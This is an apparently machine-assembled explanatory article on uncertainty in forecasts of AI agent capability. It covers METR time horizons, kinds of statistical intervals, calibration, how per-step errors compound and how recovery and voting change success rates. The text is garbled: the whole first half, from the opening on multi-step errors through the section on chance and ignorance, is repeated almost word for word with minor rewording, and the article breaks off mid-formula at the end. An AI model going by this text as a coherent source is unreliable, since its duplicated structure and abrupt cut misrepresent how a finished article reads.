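# Uncertainty in forecasts of AI capability and risk on multi-step tasks

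## What a range in an AI forecast claims

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do at some later date and what harm they might cause. Many forecasts concern agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them take a series of actions, such as running code, towards a goal. An agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right completes a 100-step task without error 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it does so only 13 percent of the time, so misjudging the per-step rate by one percentage point can change the forecast for the whole task by a factor of almost three. A single number is therefore a poor forecast. Careful forecasters give a range instead, though two ranges that look similar can mean quite different things.

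In December 2025, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### What METR measured

METR gives agents a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result as a success or a failure. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to finish. Within a run, the agent takes many steps. In each step, the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing the next action. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the usual number as six independent runs per task.

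Each task also has a human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR arrives at this number. Typically, about four engineers are timed on the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (for attempts of 2 and 8 hours, this is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5). For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate.

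An agent's probability of success, plotted against human time, is its success curve. Nguyen and Fithian write *p*(*t*) for the average probability that the agent solves a task of human time *t*, over some defined population of tasks, and assume that this probability falls steadily as *t* grows. The time horizon at success level *q* is then the human time at which the curve passes through *q*:

th<sub>*q*</sub> = *p*<sup>−1</sup>(*q*)

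For Opus 4.5 and *q* = 0.5, METR's estimate of that point is 4 hours 49 minutes.

The hours measure human work, not how long Opus 4.5 can work alone, a misreading so common that METR addresses it first in its list of common questions. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. The figure also does not justify handing over every task shorter than 4 hours 49 minutes, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, as one of the method's main authors points out in a note of clarifications for METR. According to the same note, the method gave horizons 40 to 100 times lower when applied to visual computer use, so a horizon always applies only to a particular population of tasks. Task length also differs from the volume of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because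 a thousand people could divide them up.

### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

METR's range is a confidence interval, which is a range computed from a sample to estimate a fixed unknown quantity. For a given population of tasks, Opus 4.5 has one 50 percent horizon, whether or not METR tests it. The sample could have been different, since METR might have built other tasks. A method for making 95 percent confidence intervals works if, over many fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges contain the fixed quantity. The percentage describes the method, but people very often misread it as a 95 percent probability that this particular range contains the horizon of Opus 4.5. METR found its bounds with a bootstrap, recomputing the horizon on many random resamples of the data. The lower bound is 1 hour 49 minutes because 2.5 percent of the recomputed values fell below it.

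A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026), a paper on statistical software for such ranges, likewise distinguishes them from confidence intervals, which concern fixed parameters of a model. For Opus 4.5, the future observation could be the horizon METR would measure in a second test with newly built tasks. A prediction interval for that result has to be wider than the confidence interval from the first test, because the second test adds its own sampling error to that of the first.

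Most readers want a forecast about later models, but METR's interval for Opus 4.5 covers only that model's horizon. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That lies within the Opus 4.5 interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but neither this result nor one of 40 hours would show whether the interval was accurate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) does give a prediction interval. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50 percent horizon of any model at the end of that year. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and a long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year, then raised her forecast somewhat in case the trend had sped up. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more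 than about 40.

A credible interval holds a stated share of the probability in a Bayesian model, which starts from prior probabilities and revises them in light of data. An analyst could start with a belief about Opus 4.5 based on earlier models, add the data from METR's runs, and conclude that the horizon lies between two values with 95 percent probability. People wrongly draw this kind of conclusion from confidence intervals. A credible interval does support it, but the result depends on the prior. METR's comments on Opus 4.5 show how much that can matter. When METR published the estimate, it said that it did not think the high upper bound reflected the model's actual capabilities, and that a horizon above 20 hours would surprise it. It based this on experience with the model and on other benchmarks, which the bootstrap does not use. A credible interval that included this knowledge would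 probably have ended well below 20 hours. Randahl and colleagues warn against treating the two terms as interchangeable, because credible intervals describe a state of knowledge and are not guaranteed to contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples.

### Quantiles and factors

The ends of all these ranges are quantiles, or percentiles when expressed in hundredths. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. Cotra's 15 and 40 hours are her 20th and 80th percentiles, so the range between them holds 60 percent of the probability. METR's bounds are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its resampled results, so its range holds 95 percent. The widths of two ranges are comparable only if both ranges hold the same share. If Cotra's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (an assumption, since she gave only three points), her 95 percent range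 would run from roughly 8 to 75 hours.

A logarithmic scale suits these ranges because horizons have grown by doubling, and the natural error for a quantity that grows by multiplication is a factor. In hours, METR's range for Opus 4.5 looks badly lopsided, reaching 3 hours below the estimate and more than 15 hours above it. An error of two hours either way would be trivial for a model with a horizon of a month and absurd for GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023 whose estimated horizon is 4 minutes, whereas a factor of two makes sense for both. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a factor of two takes up the same space everywhere. METR also gives its historical error bars as a factor of about two in each direction.

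The table restates four ranges in this way. It includes a later interval for Opus 4.5, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Quantity | Estimate | Range | Kind of range | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, December 2025 (METR) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 95% confidence | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.5, later data file (Metavert) | 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h | 95% confidence | 1.8 | 2.1 |
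| Opus 4.6 (Cotra) | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 95% confidence | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Longest horizon at end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 h | 15 to 40 h | 60% prediction | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Cotra's range is nearly symmetric when each end is compared with the central estimate as a ratio. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is still lopsided when measured this way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for setting an upper bound.

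Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor need not mean the same gain in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data, they found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

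### Chance and ignorance

For some tasks, a success rate of 50 percent is like a coin toss, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatory. The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance about something already fixed.

An example from METR separates differences between tasks from chance within a task. A GPT-5 agent had a 50 percent time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had been a fair coin toss, six runs would have all had the same result on only about 3 percent of the tasks. So the 50 percent mostly reflects differences between tasks. For someone about to hand over a particular two-hour task, the main unknown is which group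 it belongs to, and a few trial runs would help a lot in finding out.

The human times are also fixed, but running the agent more times doesn't reduce the uncertainty about them. METR's calculation treats each one as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14 percent. The increase is modest, but the reanalysis assumes that errors on different tasks are independent and partly cancel. If METR's human testers were all slow or all fast, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

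## What a range in an AI forecast claims

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a later date and what harm they might cause. Many concern agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them take a series of actions, such as running code, towards a goal. Small errors in a forecast compound when a task has many steps. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99 completes all of them correctly 37 percent of the time. At 0.98 per step, it does so 13 percent of the time, so a forecaster who misjudges the success rate per step by one percentage point misjudges the rate for the whole task by a factor of almost three. A single number is therefore a poor forecast, and careful forecasters give a range. Two ranges can look alike but mean quite different things.

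In December 2025, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### What METR measured

METR gives agents a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result as a success or a failure. A run is one complete attempt at one task. Each run has many steps, and in each step the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result. METR usually does six independent runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

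Each task also has a human time, the time a skilled person needs for it. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically times about four engineers on the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. This mean averages by ratio, so attempts of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours (twice 2 and half of 8), where the ordinary average is 5. METR had no valid timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

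An agent's probability of success, plotted against human time, is its success curve. Nguyen and Fithian write *p*(*t*) for the average probability that the agent solves a task of human time *t*, over some defined population of tasks, and assume that this probability falls steadily as *t* grows. The time horizon at success level *q* is then the human time at which the curve passes through *q*:

th<sub>*q*</sub> = *p*<sup>−1</sup>(*q*)

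For Opus 4.5 and *q* = 0.5, METR's estimate of that point is 4 hours 49 minutes.

The hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long Opus 4.5 can work alone, a misreading that METR addresses first in its list of common questions. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. A horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes also doesn't mean that every shorter task can be handed over to the model. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, according to a clarifying note for METR by one of the method's main authors. The same note reports that the method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, so a horizon applies only to the population of tasks it was measured on. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because many people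 could divide them up.

### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

METR's range is a confidence interval, which is a range computed from a sample to estimate a fixed unknown quantity. For a given population of tasks, Opus 4.5 has one 50 percent horizon, whether or not METR tests it. The sample could have been different, since METR might have built other tasks. A method for making 95 percent confidence intervals works if, over many fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges contain the fixed quantity. The percentage describes the method, and it is easy to misread it as a 95 percent probability that this particular range contains the horizon of Opus 4.5. METR found its bounds with a bootstrap, which recomputes the horizon on many random resamples of the data. The lower bound is 1 hour 49 minutes because 2.5 percent of the recomputed values fell below it.

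A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026), a paper on statistical software for such ranges, distinguishes them from confidence intervals, which concern fixed parameters. For Opus 4.5, the future observation could be the horizon that METR would measure in a second test with newly built tasks. A prediction interval for that result has to be wider than the confidence interval, because the second test adds its own sampling error to that of the first.

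METR's interval for the horizon of Opus 4.5, 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, is not a forecast about later models. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That falls within the interval, but neither that result nor one of 40 hours would show whether the interval was accurate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) does give a prediction interval. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest 50 percent horizon of any model at the end of that year. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours and a long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year, then went somewhat higher in case the trend had sped up. Her middle value was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

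A credible interval contains a stated share of the probability in a Bayesian model, which starts from prior probabilities and revises them in light of data. An analyst could start with a belief about Opus 4.5 based on earlier models, add the data from METR's runs, and conclude that the horizon lies between two values with 95 percent probability. People wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. A credible interval depends on the prior, and METR's comments on Opus 4.5 show how much that can matter. When METR published the estimate, it said that it did not think the high upper bound reflected the model's actual capabilities, and that a horizon above 20 hours would surprise it. It based this partly on experience with the model outside the test suite, which the bootstrap does not include. A credible interval that took this knowledge into account would probably have had a lower upper end.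 Randahl and colleagues warn that credible intervals express a state of knowledge and cannot simply be read as confidence intervals.

### Quantiles and factors

The ends of all these ranges are quantiles, which are values below which a given share of the probability lies. Quantiles expressed in hundredths are called percentiles. Cotra's 15 and 40 hours are her 20th and 80th percentiles, so the range between them holds 60 percent of the probability. METR's bounds are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its resampled results, so its range holds 95 percent of those results. The widths of two ranges are comparable only if both ranges hold the same share. If Cotra's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (an assumption, since she gave only three points), her 95 percent range would run from roughly 8 to 75 hours.

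The logarithmic scale suits time horizons because they have grown by doubling, and error in a quantity that grows by multiplication is naturally expressed as a factor. In hours, METR's range for Opus 4.5 looks badly lopsided, reaching 3 hours below the estimate and more than 15 hours above it. An error of two hours either way would be trivial for a model with a horizon of a month and absurd for GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model with an estimated horizon of 4 minutes, but an error of a factor of two makes sense for both. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers the same distance everywhere. METR also gives its historical error bars as a factor, of about two in each direction.

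The table restates four ranges this way. It includes a later interval for Opus 4.5, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Quantity | Estimate | Range | Kind of range | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, December 2025 (METR) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 95% confidence | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.5, later data file (Metavert) | 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h | 95% confidence | 1.8 | 2.1 |
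| Opus 4.6 (Cotra) | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 95% confidence | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Longest horizon at end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 h | 15 to 40 h | 60% prediction | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The two ends of Cotra's range are about the same factor away from her central estimate. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is lopsided even when measured this way. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little basis for an upper bound.

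Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same gain in ability, though. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data, they found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

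### Chance and ignorance

An agent with a 50 percent success rate may, on some tasks, succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, as distinct from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about something already fixed.

METR reports that a GPT-5 agent had a 50 percent time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on every run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3 percent of the tasks. The 50 percent figure therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than chance variation between runs. For someone who wants to give the agent a particular two-hour task, the main unknown is which group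 the task belongs to, and a few trial runs would greatly reduce that uncertainty.

More runs do not, however, reduce the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included this uncertainty when estimating the horizons, and the confidence intervals widened by 14 percent. This increase is modest, as expected when errors differ from task to task and partly cancel. A systematic error would not cancel, and one as large as the typical spread between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

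Better data can reduce uncertainty about a quantity that has not changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from over 20 hours to about 10, although the model was the same.

Forecasters sometimes widen a range by judgment to cover uncertainty they can't calculate. METR did this in November 2026, when it estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than in an earlier period. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), one index of test results gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The wider range is better for planning because it covers more of the uncertainty, but Infobae reports no percentage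 for it, and without one nobody can check the range against a record of outcomes.

### Calibration and sharpness

Checking a forecaster's ranges means measuring their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about ninety of a hundred 90 percent ranges should contain the outcome. A single range is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated, because even good 90 percent ranges miss about one time in ten.

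Calibration is easy to achieve on its own. A forecaster who has to give a 90 percent range for the horizon of each model METR has tested could give the same range every time, the one that holds the middle 90 percent of all the horizons, or something like a few seconds to half a day. Nine in ten outcomes would fall inside, so the forecaster would be calibrated. But the answers would be useless, because they wouldn't distinguish the weakest model from the strongest. They would lack sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are. Narrow ranges without calibration are worse still, because people may rely on precision that is not there. A good forecaster makes the ranges as narrow as calibration allows.

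The check also needs outcomes, and the kinds of interval differ here too. Nobody will ever observe the true horizon of Opus 4.5, only further estimates of it. Cotra's forecast does have an outcome, but it is itself an estimate with a wide interval. Her middle value was 24 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it used through the spring of 2026.

### Two lengths and two kinds of compounding

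Cotra's forecast contains two lengths of time. The 24 hours are how long a task takes a human. The eleven and a half months between her forecast and the end of 2026 are the lead time, or how far ahead of the outcome the forecast is made. The two vary independently, since one can forecast next week's result on a month-long task or performance on ten-minute tasks in 2030. Errors compound over both lengths, but through mechanisms that have little in common.

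An agent's mistakes compound over the course of a task, because a wrong assumption at an early step can spoil every later step that depends on it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. But an agent may also notice a mistake and repair it, so multiplying step probabilities, as in the 100-step example, gives only a first approximation.

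Errors compound when a forecast chains several estimates together. For the horizon to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to a working month, or 167 hours, it must double 5.1 times. That takes 20 months if each doubling takes four months, the pace in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and 36 months if each takes seven, the slow end of the long-run trend that METR reports. Varying the starting point over METR's interval as well widens the range to between 12 months (from the upper end, at the faster pace) and 46 months (from the lower end, at the slower pace). If the two errors are independent, both extremes are less likely to occur together than either is alone, so 12 to 46 months is not a 95 percent range. A longer chain can widen the range further. In a timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one poorly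 known parameter governs how the doublings speed up, and according to METR it can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The measured horizon already accounts for the agent's compounding errors, because METR scores whole runs and every uncorrected error lowers the success rate. A forecaster who takes a horizon of five hours and then subtracts something for accumulated errors on five-hour tasks counts those errors twice. Measurements of the agent don't capture how the forecaster's own errors compound, so the forecaster has to add that uncertainty to the range separately.

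## How errors add up over the steps of a task

A measured time horizon already reflects an agent's errors and repairs. A forecaster who knows only the agent's reliability on single steps has to work out how errors and repairs affect the whole task, and the result depends heavily on how one error affects later steps.

### Independent steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of success is then

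*P* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

Setting *P* to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent completes with that probability:

*n*<sub>*s*</sub> = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If an agent has a 99 percent chance of completing each step (*p* = 0.99), it has about a 90 percent chance of completing 10 steps and about a 50 percent chance of completing 69.

In practice, *p* has to be estimated from data. An analyst who counts ten errors in 1,000 independent steps would put *p* at 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.98 to 0.995. For a task of 100 steps, the central forecast is a 37 percent chance of success, but the interval widens from 1.5 percentage points to almost 50, running from 13 to 61 percent.

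Because ln(*P*) = *n* ln(*p*), where *p* is the chance of success at each step and *P* is the chance of completing all *n* steps, a small relative error in *p* becomes a relative error about *n* times as large in *P*. If the estimate of *p* is 0.1 percent too high, the forecast for 100 steps is about 10 percent too high.

The error rate, 1 − *p*, is easier to work with. When errors are rare, an agent completes tasks of about 0.69 / (1 − *p*) steps half the time, so halving the error rate doubles that length. The analyst's interval for the error rate runs from 0.5 to 2 percent, which corresponds to task lengths from 138 steps down to 34. Both ranges span a factor of four, so a forecast of the length an agent can manage has about the same uncertainty, measured as a ratio, as the error rate. By the same measure, a forecast of the chance of success at a fixed length becomes more uncertain as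 that length grows.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to explain how the length of tasks can grow exponentially while scores on short tests flatten out. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.5 and then to 99.75 percent, the longest task it can complete half the time grows from 69 to 138 to 277 steps, even though its accuracy seems to be approaching a ceiling. This makes forecasting difficult, because reliably telling 99.5 from 99.75 percent takes several thousand observed steps at each level.

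The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant over the task, steps are independent and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and their experiments show where it fails.

### A test with a running sum

The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model correctly adds the word's number to the total it last reported, even if that total was wrong. This separates accuracy on a single turn from success over the whole run.

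Sinha and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion) on 100 runs each. The models had to answer without writing out any intermediate work. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

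Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the context, the text a model receives as input, which included all earlier turns, and the model's own mistakes in that text. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so many wrong sums in the context make another wrong sum more likely.

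Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the earlier answers in the record were correct, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Such errors did not lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after wrong answers as after correct ones, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Instructing models to recheck their totals helped much less. The Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself.

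Reasoning also lengthened the list of words a model could add up in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed on lists of more than six words without reasoning. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at an accuracy of at least 80 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and the other models from 2025.

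Two further results complicate forecasts built from the reliability of a task's parts. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding numbers alone, even over many turns, but lost accuracy when they had to do both and keep track of the total. Multiplying the success rates of the separate operations would have given much too high a forecast. Changing how many steps the model did per turn, with the total number of steps fixed, also changed the results, and in different ways for different models, so *n* has no single correct value even for a task this simple.

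### Dependence between steps

Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, doesn't lower the chance of an error-free run, because it only begins after an error. The probability of *n* correct steps in a row is the product of each step's probability of being correct given that all earlier steps were right. In the running-sum task, error-free runs are shorter because accuracy falls even when all earlier steps were right. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that can still succeed after an error.

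Clustered errors can also distort the estimate of *p*. Suppose that errors come in bursts of five and that a burst starts about once in 500 steps. Average accuracy is 99 percent, so *p*<sup>*n*</sup> gives a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without error. The true chance is 82 percent, the probability that no burst starts in those steps. The first figure is too low because averaging over all steps counts each burst as five separate errors.

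Dependence can also push success below the forecast. If per-step accuracy is 99.5 percent for the first 50 steps and drops to 98.5 percent for the next 50 because the context has grown, the probability of an error-free run is 37 percent. An analyst who measured *p* on short tasks would have forecast 61 percent.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They inferred these causes from reading the failures, without the controlled rewriting that makes the running-sum result convincing.

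### Recovery

An agent that notices and repairs its errors has a higher chance of success than *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A simple model has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability *e*, and an agent that is off track returns with probability *r*. The task succeeds if the agent is on track after the last step.

Take *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.05. After one step, the agent is on track with probability 0.99. After two, the probability is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.9806, slightly more than the 0.9801 without recovery. After *n* steps it is

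*P*<sub>*n*</sub> = *r*/(*r* + *e*) + [*e*/(*r* + *e*)] × (1 − *e* − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For 100 steps, this gives 83 percent instead of 37. The difference grows with the number of steps. At 1,000 steps, the agent still has an 83 percent chance of being on track, because slips and returns balance out, while *p*<sup>*n*</sup> is only 0.004 percent.

Agents can succeed after making errors. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on four sets of tasks. Depending on the task set, 3.8 to 14.0 percent of the steps in successful runs were wrong, compared with 31.9 to 64.6 percent in failed runs. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, about one of which was wrong. These shares overstate the number of separate mistakes, because the experts also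 labelled later steps as wrong if they depended on an earlier error that the agent had not yet corrected.

The same data show that per-step averages can be misleading. The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before reaching the steps where its errors would have piled up.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often a small model repairs its errors. Li and Cai ran Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench and on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software tools, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to identify wrong steps and judge whether the agent later repaired them. In one case, a user wanted a spending limit worth 20,000 renminbi. The agent converted the sum to 2,857 dollars but set the limit at 20,000, then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

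Such repairs were uncommon. About 84 percent of runs contained an error. The agent later repaired 19 percent of the wrong steps, and it repaired every error in 14 percent of the runs with errors. On τ²-bench, 96 percent of runs contained an error, and the agent repaired every error in only 3 percent of those.

These figures probably include many harmless errors. On τ²-bench, the agent made no errors or repaired all of them in about 7 percent of runs, yet Qwen3-8B scored 33.6 percent on that benchmark. If the judged runs resembled the scored ones, about a quarter of all runs passed despite an error that the agent never repaired. Either those errors did not affect the result, or the judge marked too many steps as wrong.

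A 19 percent repair rate also differs from a 19 percent chance of recovery at every step. If the agent repairs 19 percent of its errors immediately and never repairs the rest, the effective error rate falls by only 19 percent. The table compares this case with the two-state model for a 100-step task.

| Recovery | 2% errors per step | 1% errors per step | 0.5% errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*p*<sup>*n*</sup>) | 13% | 37% | 61% |
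| 19% of errors repaired at once, the rest permanent | 19% | 44% | 67% |
| 1% chance of recovery at each step | 37% | 57% | 74% |
| 5% chance of recovery at each step | 71% | 83% | 91% |

Persistent recovery raises and narrows the forecast range, from 13–61 percent to 71–91 percent. But the forecaster also needs a value for *r*. At an error rate of 1 percent, raising *r* from 1 to 10 percent raises the chance of success from 57 to 91 percent. For errors that can't be undone, such as sending an email by mistake, *r* is zero. Fan and colleagues give such errors as a reason why mistakes with tools are harder to undo than mistakes in mathematics.

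A forecaster also cannot assume that a model will repair a larger share of its errors when it makes fewer of them. When Li and Cai trained Qwen3-8B with a standard form of reinforcement learning, it made fewer errors but repaired about the same share of them. Their method, which trains the model on second attempts made with hints about what went wrong, raised the share of wrong steps repaired by only 2.5 percentage points. Larger models may behave differently.

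### Where longer tasks break down

If every subtask were equally reliable, the chance of completing the whole task would fall fastest over the first few subtasks. With a 90 percent chance of success on each, it would go from 90 to 81 to 73 to 66 percent. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, using HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. It either adds necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, or combines several tasks into one.

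As the number of subtasks grew, agents' success rates at first held steady or fell slowly, then dropped sharply to near zero. The drop came very early in web browsing tasks and later in operating system and database tasks. Simulated robots did much worse when their tasks were even slightly longer. So the number of subtasks at which agents fail in one domain is a poor guide to where they will fail in another, and extrapolating from results before the drop would miss it.

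The shape suggests, but doesn't prove, that later subtasks are less reliable than earlier ones, as in the running-sum experiment. The horizontal axis counts subtasks, and the number of actions each one adds differs between domains. If the number of actions rises faster than the number of subtasks, a constant error rate per action can also produce a slow decline followed by a steeper one.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model assign causes to the failed runs. They attribute a substantial share to faulty planning of subtasks, to memory limits, and to forgetting an instruction that is still in the context. An early planning error is especially damaging because later actions build on it. The labels deserve moderate trust because the model agreed well with one human annotator on 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but two human experts agreed less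 well with each other (0.61).

### Small steps and voting

Software around a model can also catch errors before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. In earlier tests, single models failed beyond five or six disks.

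The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. For every move, the software collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since those contained more errors. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

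Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes is

1 / (1 + [(1 − *p*)/*p*]<sup>*k*</sup>)

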